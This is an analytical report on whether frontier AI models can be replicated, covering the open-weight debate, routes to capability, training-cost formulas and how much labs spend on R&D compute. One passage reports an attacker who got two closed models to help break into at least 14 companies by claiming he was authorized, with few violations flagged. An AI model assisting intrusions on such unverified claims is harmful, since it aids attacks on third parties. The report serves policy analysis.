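# Compute, data and talent costs as barriers to replicating frontier AI models

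## The argument over withheld weights and how to test it

A frontier AI model is a model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Only a few companies build them. The leading American ones, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly keep their frontier models on computers they control and sell access to them, while several Chinese companies publish theirs for anyone to download. People who worry about misuse, for instance by hackers or makers of biological weapons, often want developers to keep the most capable models private. Critics reply that this is futile because somebody else will soon build the same thing. Supporters of keeping models private answer that few can pay for the chips, data and skilled staff needed to do so, and that privacy therefore does hold the rest back. Whether they are right about a particular model depends on how much replication costs,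 who can afford it, and how quickly the cost falls.

The dispute reached Washington in earnest in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model performed nearly as well as leading US models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration weighed action against such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict them, but Anthropic did not.

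### Weights, training and serving

The core of an AI model is its weights, a list of learned numbers. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* explains that models have billions of weights, and the largest have trillions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it.

Developers produce weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. Post-training then turns the result into a useful assistant or agent. ChinaTechNews' *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a republished Vox article, describes physicians, mathematicians and computer scientists grading the model's answers, followed by millions of rounds of trial-and-error practice. Each stage can take months. The developer then serves the model, a step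 also called inference, by loading the weights onto chips and computing an answer to each request. The developer pays for training once per model but pays for serving as long as anyone uses it.

A developer can withhold a model's weights and still let customers use the model through an API, an interface that passes their text to the developer's servers and returns the answer. The developer can refuse a request, close an account, or serve only a short list of customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. An open-weight model gives the developer none of these options. The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

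Withholding weights therefore controls who possesses a model, but people without the weights may still be able to use it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the security writer Tom Uren (2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had authorization for his work, and they flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. The safeguards on the service failed, and estimates of training costs have no bearing on that kind of failure.

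### The two arguments

The case that withholding is futile runs roughly as follows:

1. The techniques for building a frontier model are widely known, and no scarce material stands in the way.
2. Rival developers can therefore match a new capability within months.
3. At least one of those rivals will publish its weights.
4. So withholding the original weights keeps the capability from nobody for long.

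The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan come close to this form of the argument in the Knight Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, but that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and adversaries, "especially nation-states", can catch up within months. They add that open-weight models and API access already keep publicly available AI within a few months of the frontier. Uren applies the same reasoning to hacking alone and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

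Others share only part of this argument. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, and Kevin Xu oppose bans in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, mainly for the sake of education, innovation and competition. They also argue that American limits would be futile for the country because they would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar argument. These arguments against a government ban do not settle whether a single company gains anything by keeping its own best model private.

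The cost-barrier reply has a different structure:

1. Reaching the frontier takes a great deal of compute (the work of large numbers of advanced chips), together with data and skilled staff.
2. Few organizations can pay for these or obtain them.
3. No cheaper route leads to the same capability.
4. So everyone else goes without the capability for as long as the weights stay private.

Anthropic has made the fullest public case for compute as the limiting input. In *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, it grants that talent, data and better algorithms all matter but argues that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also argues that clever engineering can't make up the shortfall, because finding better algorithms takes experiments,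 which themselves need compute. It notes that executives at leading Chinese labs name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint. Anthropic sells closed models in competition with these labs, and the executives want to buy more chips, so both have a stake in the claim, but they agree on it despite being competitors.

That paper is about chip exports, and Anthropic said in July that it has never advocated a ban on open weights. The paper supports the cost-barrier reply's claim that compute is scarce and decisive, but it is closer to the critics on whether a cheaper route exists. It puts American models only "several months" ahead and attributes the short lead to smuggled chips, rented data centers outside China, and large-scale copying of American models' outputs. Anthropic thinks that closing those channels, which governments have not yet done, would make a lead of 12 to 24 months possible.

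Lambert's own observations complicate a simple version of the reply. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) found that open models were staying about six months behind the top three American labs, even though those labs have vastly more resources and many people would have expected the gap to grow. More money evidently buys a lead, but a much smaller one than the difference in spending would suggest.

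The two arguments also focus on different actors who might be kept out. Suppose that five organizations can afford to match a given model and ten thousand cannot. The cost-barrier reply is correct about the ten thousand only while none of the five publishes its model's weights. Once one does, the others need to pay only for downloading and running a model, not for training one. So the decisions of the richest followers matter as much as the budgets of the poorest actors, and those decisions can change. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China. But Anthropic sees some of them starting to keep their best models proprietary, and Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Beijing is moving towards a security review before frontier models are released.

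### Four routes to the same capability

Most people who speak of replication mean training a model from scratch. This achieves functional replication, meaning a model with the same capability but different weights. The developer pays for all of the pre-training, the post-training and the experiments that lead up to them. Published research lowers the total cost, but the developer still has to pay for the computing.

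Downloading an open-weight model and training it further is much cheaper than training one from scratch, because someone else has already paid for pre-training and the actor adds only what the model lacks. How well this works depends on the skill. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), Lambert expected open models to stay fairly close to the frontier in coding, because public code on sites such as GitHub supplies much of the training material. He was less sure about advanced hacking, because he did not know how much expert knowledge had gone into Mythos.

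Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer copy some of a closed model's capabilities without having its weights. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, but says effective distillation still requires a minimum amount of compute. How much of Chinese models' performance distillation explains is contested. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he did not think Kimi K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation", according to Lawfare.

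The last route is to obtain the withheld weights themselves, through theft, a leak or an insider. This is the only route that yields the same model, and its cost does not depend on the cost of training. A model that cost billions to develop could be cheap to steal if its owner guards it badly. Because an estimate of replication costs does not measure how well the weights are protected, it can show at most that the other routes are expensive.

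Someone who obtains the weights by any of these routes still needs the compute to run them. Lambert's rough guess was that a model of the size he imagined for Mythos would need on the order of 100 high-end Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, though he warns against using this as a reference figure. Far fewer people can manage that than can download a file. A copy of the weights also doesn't make its holder a frontier developer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander recalls that early critics of open AI feared it would, before it became clear how much training depends on compute. He writes that holders of open weights today can use a model "but not improve upon it" as a frontier lab could.

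Developers can combine these routes, for example by starting from an open-weight model and training it on a stronger model's answers. The barrier for any one actor is the cost of the cheapest combination it can use. The original developer's spending is at best a rough upper limit on that cost.

### Which capability, which actor, which date

Much of the disagreement arises because people don't say which target they mean. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. The cost of training the best model rises each year, but the cost of reaching a particular capability level falls steeply once somebody has reached it. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

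An actor that wants to match the whole frontier must therefore spend more each year just to keep its place, and must do well at everything from law to biology. Matching last year's frontier gets cheaper over time, because the target is fixed while efficiency improves. If someone has published a model that good, the actor only has to pay for the hardware to run it. The cost of acquiring a single dangerous skill is somewhere between the two. When the skill first appears, it may exist only in the most expensive model in the world, but an actor that wants only that skill can skip the model's other abilities, and the level it has to reach stays fixed from then on.

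Even "hacking" is too broad a category for judging what withholding weights achieves. Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. It performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks but was weaker at discovering and exploiting new vulnerabilities. Someone who fears routine break-ins would conclude that withholding had achieved almost nothing, while someone who fears the discovery of unknown flaws in critical software would see evidence that a gap remained.

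The difficulty of replicating a frontier model varies as much by actor as by capability. Kapoor and Narayanan are thinking mainly of nation-states when they write about matching the frontier within months, and their claim can be true even if a criminal group has no prospect of training anything comparable. An actor's ability to replicate a model also depends on more than money. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data but lack chips and capital. A wealthy state could instead have the capital but lack AI researchers.

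The date matters because both sides of the comparison change. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Judgements also become outdated quickly. In April 2026 Lambert thought it was too soon to treat hacking as a general reason to stop progress in open models. By the end of October, after a wave of critical software vulnerabilities, he had published a piece on Interconnects titled "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?"

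### The test

With a capability, an actor and a date fixed, the question becomes answerable. Withholding restricts an actor for as long as the cheapest route available to it costs more than it can command in money, chips, data and skill. In symbols, let C(r, K, t) be the cost of reaching capability K by route r at date t, and let B(a, t) be what actor a can command at that date. The restriction holds while

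min over r of C(r, K, t) > B(a, t).

Both sides of the comparison are lists, and an actor must cover every item. An actor with a billion dollars still cannot train a model if nobody will sell or rent it the chips. The comparison matters only for actors that could have used the weights if the developer had released them, because withholding makes no difference to an actor that could not run the model anyway.

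The result is a length of time. In an invented example, a model's final training run used 5×10^26 arithmetic operations, the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year, and a small actor can command 5×10^24 operations, a hundredth of the original. If the actor's means stay the same and compute is its only obstacle, it must wait log(100)/log(3), or about 4.2 years. A richer developer that can command a third of the original compute catches up after one year. The smaller actor still waits 4.2 years if that developer keeps its weights private, but only one year if the developer publishes them as soon as it catches up and the actor can run the model.

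The logarithm also determines how accurate a cost estimate has to be. If costs fall threefold each year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes the estimated wait by less than eight months, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten changes it by about two years. A rough estimate is therefore enough for a small actor facing a wait of many years, but even a good one may be of little use to a large lab that is a few months behind.

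The dispute is much narrower if withholding weights is treated as a way to delay the spread of capabilities. Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can patch software or stockpile protective equipment. She values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private because it lengthens that buffer. Lambert opposes bans but called a lag of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing". The Knight Institute essay concedes that restricting access might help in the short run. The remaining disagreement is over how long the delay lasts, for whom, and whether anyone uses it well.

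The estimate starts with the cost of the final training run and adds the experiments and failed runs behind it. It then accounts for the supply of chips, the split of spending between pre-training and post-training, the price of data, human feedback and training environments, and the need for skilled staff. It also corrects for efficiency gains over time and for distillation. The record of how fast followers have caught up provides a check on the result. The last topics are the hardware and expertise needed to use a set of weights, and the budgets of the actors who might want them.

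## Estimating the cost of the final training run

The final training run is the one that produces the released model, pre-training and post-training together. Its computing bill is the easiest part of the cost of replication to estimate, because it depends on only four numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate it as follows:

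cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

FLOP (floating-point operations) is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The expression in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour. Dividing the run's FLOP by this number gives chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and multiplying those by the hourly price per chip gives the cost in dollars.

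### Where the four numbers come from

Some developers publish the FLOP of a run, but more often somebody has to work it out. A model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition to produce a prediction, and adjusting the weights afterwards takes about twice as much work again. That makes six operations per weight per token:

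FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each token, so only those active weights count toward its training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, prefers to estimate compute from model size and training data rather than from hardware, which usually requires a guess about utilization, according to *Estimation*, the guide to its model database. Developers of closed models rarely publish either the size or the data, so Epoch relies on reports about hardware or on benchmark scores for those models. It considers its best-documented estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, only to within a factor of about 31. Cost is proportional to FLOP, so the cost estimate is off by the same factor as the compute estimate.

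A chip's peak speed comes from its specifications and depends on how many bits represent each number. For Nvidia's H800, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.513×10^15 with 8-bit numbers. The H800 is a version of the H100 made to comply with American export rules. It computes as fast as the H100, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) notes that Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

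Utilization is the share of the chips' peak performance that a training run achieves. No run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, while Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training on H800s, which have weaker connections between chips. Utilization is lower in reinforcement learning because the model has to generate its own attempts at each task, which keeps the chips less busy. Denain and Wu give 5–20% for this stage in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either range.

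The price per chip-hour is what a cloud company charges for the use of one chip for an hour, including its share of the server, network and electricity. Denain and Wu use $1.50 to $3. In its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI called $2 per H100-hour the general industry trend.

### The running example

The invented model from the previous section used 5×10^26 operations. At the 16-bit peak, 35% utilization and $2 an hour:

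5×10^26 ÷ (9.89×10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 400 million chip-hours

400 million × $2 ≈ $800 million

A hundred thousand chips would need about 167 days to do this work. The total is sensitive to the two inputs that outsiders know least about:

| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $840 million | $1.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
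| 35% | 401 million | $600 million | $800 million | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | 281 million | $420 million | $560 million | $840 million |

The highest estimate in the table is almost seven times the lowest, although every cell is for the same model. Reinforcement learning can also change the total. If it used a fifth of the operations at 10% utilization and the rest ran at 35%, the cost at $2 an hour would rise from $800 million to $1.2 billion.

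Two dollars an hour was a fair price for an H100 in 2024 and 2025 but is low for late 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40%, citing demand for Anthropic's coding tools, the popularity of open models and newly funded AI companies. In mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), one index of transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The running example, which costs $800 million at $2, would cost $1.1 billion at the first of these prices and $1.4 billion at the second.

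The estimate must also use the price and peak speed of the same chip. A South Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, gave September rents of $3.28 for an H100 and $6.75 for the newer and faster B200. Combining the B200's price with the H100's speed would roughly double the estimate.

### Checking the method on DeepSeek-V3

A few developers, including the Chinese lab DeepSeek, publish enough to test the formula. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an open-weight model with 37 billion active weights out of 671 billion. It lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training text and 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, or less than two months on 2,048 chips. Training the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took only 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total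 is $5.576 million.

The FLOP of pre-training follows from the active weights and the tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24

At the running example's 35% utilization, the formula predicts 2.64 million chip-hours, within about 1% of what DeepSeek reported for pre-training. The close match is partly luck, since Denain and Wu's utilization range of 15–35% gives estimates from 2.6 to 6.2 million.

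The same numbers can be used to calculate the utilization DeepSeek achieved. Dividing 3.3×10^24 operations by what the chips could have done in 2.664 million hours at their 16-bit peak again gives about 35%. But DeepSeek did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, and measured against Denain and Wu's 8-bit peak, utilization was only 23%. Either percentage gives the right cost if it is used with the peak it was calculated from. Counting all 671 billion weights is a larger error, because it raises the FLOP eighteenfold and implies that the chips ran at six times their theoretical maximum.

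*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently checks DeepSeek's figures with its own scaling formulas and estimates 2.9×10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours. It puts the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, almost entirely because it assumes a lower hourly price. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft, prices roughly 3 million H800-hours for the successor model V3.2 at $12 million, or $4 each, which is too high if $2 an hour is right. Chip-hours are evidently a more reliable measure than dollars, and estimates are easier to compare when converted back to hours.

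Other models give similar results. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison. That implies 33% utilization. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that Apertus-70B took about 6 million hours on H200 chips for about 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 29%. So 35% is a reasonable assumption for pre-training, though slightly high. None of these models had the long reinforcement learning of a 2026 frontier model, and the formula has not been comparably tested for that part of a run.

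DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers less than many readers assumed. The company states that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation removes one component of a model to see what it contributed). The figure is GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, so it also excludes salaries and data. Critics allege that DeepSeek saved further money by learning from other companies' models. Only someone who already knows the training method and gets it right the first time could train a 2024 frontier-class model for less than $6 million, although Willison took the figure to show that anyone now could.

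### The historical baseline

The standard study of how these costs have grown is *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), from Epoch and Stanford University. It estimates costs for up to 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. The revised paper, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, keeps 41 of them and finds the same growth rate.

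They used three methods. They prefer the first, which estimates the amortized cost, meaning the value the hardware loses during the run plus the cost of electricity. They assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year because better chips keep arriving. The second multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices, as in the formula above. The third estimates the cost of a model's whole development, including staff and experiments. They applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

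Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 under the first method (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and GPT-4 was the most expensive model at $40 million. Using rental prices instead gave almost the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year, but the estimates for individual models were about twice as high on average. The growth rate is therefore much more certain than the cost of any one model. For models trained on ordinary GPUs, Cottier and colleagues put the 90% range of an amortized estimate at 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

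On average, AI chips account for 44% of the amortized hardware and energy cost of a final training run. Other server components make up 29%, the network that joins the servers 17%, and energy about 9%. Only the third method includes staff. In it, researchers and engineers account for 29–49% of the total, computing hardware for 47–64%, and energy for 2–6%. The staff share falls to 19–33% if company stock, which is hard to value, is excluded.

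Meta's replication attempt also allows a rare comparison between these estimates and an actual cost. According to its logbook, the OPT-175B run cost $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortized method $700,000. For BLOOM, another open model of that generation, the true cost was probably about $1.2 million, which is between the two methods' estimates for that model but nearer the amortized one. Two cases are too few to show which method is more accurate, but both methods can give figures well below the actual cost, as they did for OPT-175B.

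### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues extrapolated their trend to forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. As of December 2026, no public estimate has reached that figure.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, is one of the larger training runs with a cost estimate. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, so it skipped the first half of the formula and started from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The geometric midpoints of those ranges and of its price range give a cost of roughly $390 million. For xAI's Grok 4, released that July, Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. The 2.4-fold trend would have put the record at about $310 million by then, so costs were higher than forecast.

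Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations, the same as the invented model in the running example. The invented model costs $300 million more only because it needs 400 million chip-hours instead of 246 million. Grok 4's figures imply about 57% utilization of the 16-bit peak, which is above Epoch's typical range. Perhaps xAI ran its cluster unusually well or used 8-bit numbers for part of the run. It is just as possible that one of the estimates is wrong, since Epoch based them largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague".

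A September 2026 copy of Epoch's site still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch's database up to July 2026, shows the costliest run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or hundreds of millions of dollars. The forecast trend had reached about $740 million by July 2026.

A training run has probably passed $1 billion, as forecast, but nobody outside the labs can identify it, most likely because developers stopped disclosing the details. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. This roughly matches compute growing 5 times a year while a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year (5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4). An older copy of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the growth at 2.8 times a year, or a doubling every eight months, so the estimated pace has risen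 since 2024. At either rate, a run that continued the trend from Grok 4's record cost would have passed $1 billion during 2026. Labs can afford such a run. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### Amortized cost, rent and purchase price

"The cost of training" a model can refer to three quite different sums: the amortized cost of the cluster, the price of renting one, or the price of buying one. Amortized cost measures how much of the cluster's value one run used up, which suits a company that already owns a large cluster and will use it for years. Someone without a cluster has to pay the rental or purchase price.

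For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, against $40 million in amortized cost. They recommend the larger figure for judging "capital barriers to entry", which are the subject of the cost-barrier reply. An actor with only $40 million could not have built GPT-4, because it would have needed about twice that amount to rent the hardware and about twenty times that amount to buy it.

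The running example shows the same spread. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 167,000 chips. Epoch lists one large data center as equivalent to 700,000 H100s, with a capital cost of $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent including buildings.

| Who pays | Basis | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| An owner of a large cluster | Amortized, at half the rent | $400 million |
| A renter | 400 million hours at $2 | $800 million |
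| A buyer | 167,000 chips at $50,000 | $8.4 billion |

The buyer still has the chips afterwards and can train another model, serve customers or rent them out, so most of the $8.4 billion isn't lost, but the full sum has to be paid before there are any results. A buyer can spend less by using fewer chips and training more slowly. For example, 50,000 chips cost $2.5 billion and finish the same run in eleven months, but frontier models will have improved by then. Renting costs $800 million regardless of how many chips are used at once, provided that the cloud company will rent them for only as long as the run takes. If it requires a three-year contract, the 167,000 chips cost $8.8 billion at $2 per chip-hour, which is no cheaper than buying them.

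The owner's discount is also less certain than the table suggests. For Grok 4, Epoch calculated a cost of $490 million both at rental prices and as amortized hardware plus electricity. When chips are scarce, an owner that uses them for training also gives up the rent that others would have paid. 정 reports that in September the trading platform Ornn observed the market paying more for the four-year-old H100, when an ordinary depreciation model would have it losing value. An amortized figure that assumes a steady decline in value will understate the cost of a run at such times, even to the owner.

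Mixing these measures produced much of the confusion over DeepSeek. TechSpot contrasted the $5.5 million claim with an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the company had invested about $1.6 billion in servers. The $5.5 million is the rental cost of one run on 2,048 chips, while the $1.6 billion is the purchase price of a fleet that SemiAnalysis put at around 50,000 chips. DeepSeek shared that fleet with its parent hedge fund and also used it for trading, research and serving. A fleet of that size supplies 438 million chip-hours a year, and the V3 run needed 0.6% of them. Both numbers can be right, so the almost 300-fold difference doesn't show whether DeepSeek misreported its costs.

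Comparisons over time are also misleading when they mix amortized and rental costs. If GPT-4 followed the average in Cottier and colleagues' data, its rental cost would have been about $80 million, so the running example's rental cost of $800 million is a tenfold increase. Comparing that $800 million with GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million makes the increase look twentyfold.

A test of whether an actor can afford a model has to compare a budget and a cost of the same kind. An actor with $1 billion in cash can rent the hardware for the running example at $2 an hour but not at October's price of $2.74, and $1 billion is far below the purchase price at either date.

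## Adding the cost of experiments and failed runs

Before starting a final training run, a developer chooses the model's size, training text and training method. It makes many of those choices by running experiments on the same expensive chips that the final run will use. R&D compute includes both this earlier work and the final runs. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs accounted for roughly a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute spending.

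### What developers compute before the final run

Researchers often test an idea by training one small model with the proposed change and another without it, then comparing the two. But small models are an imperfect guide to large ones. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings larger efficiency gains as training runs grow, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a small test would understate its value. Developers therefore also run scaling experiments, in which they train a series of progressively larger models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate to the size they plan to build. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes its job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models", which includes reducing uncertainty before the company spends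 the compute.

In this report's hypothetical example, the final run costs $800 million at $2 per chip-hour. A test with a thousandth of that compute costs $800,000, and a rehearsal with a tenth costs $80 million. Together, 500 small tests and five rehearsals would cost as much as the final run.

Developers also pay for synthetic data, which is training material generated by an existing model, such as worked solutions to problems. Some of their spending goes to large models they never release because a run failed, the results were disappointing or the company changed its plans. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, an open-weight model, in favor of a closed one.

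A newer expense is AI that does some of the research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The published estimates of how labs divide their R&D compute come from 2024 and 2025, before most of this growth.

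### How Denain and Wu estimated the share

The first estimate, which Epoch AI based on media reports, covered only OpenAI and concluded that most of its compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, including roughly $500 million for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. That split could easily have been unusual for the industry or for OpenAI in other years, and companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

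Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on R&D compute in their listing documents. Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final runs separately and divide one figure by the other.

They first had to match spending to models, allowing a lag of one quarter because a company pays for a model's development months before releasing it. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released between October 2024 and September 2025.

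They then converted each model's FLOP into dollars with the formula from the previous section. Because nobody outside the companies knows the utilization or the rental price, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values for each, about four-fifths of them within the ranges given in that section. Where a company had not published enough to determine a model's FLOP, they drew the FLOP from a range too. In each round they used the same utilization and price for all the models, assuming these reflect the market or the period. This widens the uncertainty, because an overestimate for one model can't cancel an underestimate for another.

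| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

All three companies spent most of their R&D compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they released, although OpenAI's budget was 35 times MiniMax's and the companies have different business models and regulators.

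### How much the shares could be off

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu had little information about its training compute and put the cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for the year, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million that a 22.6% share implies. If they leave out the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares. This figure is a lower bound, because they could subtract the final runs of the video models but not the experiments behind them.

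The total for MiniMax is also uncertain. A separate breakdown of company spending by Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for a twelve-month period that includes those nine months. Unless the two figures measure different things, one of them is wrong. If MiniMax spent $142 million in nine months and kept spending at that rate for the other three, final runs accounted for about 17% of its R&D compute spending.

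The same breakdown puts Z.ai at $183 million for the first half of 2025, or 85% of what Denain and Wu count for the full year. When spending rises that fast, assuming a lag of two quarters instead of one could change the share substantially. Z.ai's figure also leaves out hardware the company owns, because its documents report only the fees it paid to outside providers. Including that hardware would lower the share.

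The two conflicting ranges for utilization during reinforcement learning also affect the shares. The geometric midpoint is 10% in the main text and about 3% in the appendix, so this stage costs roughly three times as much under the appendix's range. The appendix describes the simulation itself, which suggests that the published shares are based on its lower range. If the higher range is more accurate, final runs made up an even smaller share of spending than the table shows.

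These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but final runs probably still account for less than half of R&D compute spending. They would have to cost about five times the central estimate to reach half of OpenAI's spending, and about four times to reach half of Z.ai's. MiniMax comes closest, with final runs taking 48% if Hailuo 02 cost the full $51 million and the other models cost what Denain and Wu estimate.

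The shares measure spending rather than computing operations (FLOP). Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, while researchers debug code, restart failed jobs or wait between runs. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Spending is the better measure for judging who can afford a model, because developers pay for idle chips too.

### Applying the shares to the running example

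Dividing the invented model's $800 million by each share gives the R&D compute budget of a company that divides its money in the same way:

- at MiniMax's 22.6%, $3.5 billion
- at Z.ai's 12.3%, $6.5 billion
- at OpenAI's 9.6%, $8.3 billion

The development programme therefore costs about $3.5 billion to $8 billion, or four to ten times the cost of the final run. At October's rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour, the range rises to roughly $5 billion to $11 billion.

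OpenAI's share is the safest of the three to apply here because its final runs cost $480 million, the same order of magnitude as the example. The Chinese companies' shares were observed for final runs that cost around $30 million, and nobody has shown that they hold at more than 25 times that cost.

The calculation also includes some work that contributed nothing to the model. A company's R&D compute in a given year covers safety research, products such as image generators, and early experiments for models that will appear a year or two later. A fast-growing company spends especially heavily on those future models. So $8 billion is closer to the cost of running a frontier laboratory while it produces such a model than to the cost of the model alone.

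The same shares, applied to the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3's final run, give $25 million to $58 million. That is still very little for a frontier developer. At $2 per chip-hour, it buys only 3–7% of the chip-hours that 50,000 chips supply in a year.

### Whether a follower can skip the exploration

A developer that copies an existing model doesn't have to rediscover everything. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the original budget went on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer could replicate the result "for a fraction of the original cost". It might learn from publications and rumors, by studying how the model behaves, or by training on its outputs. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. On this reading, copying the hypothetical model would cost close to $800 million, and the other billions spent on developing it would not be a barrier to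 competitors.

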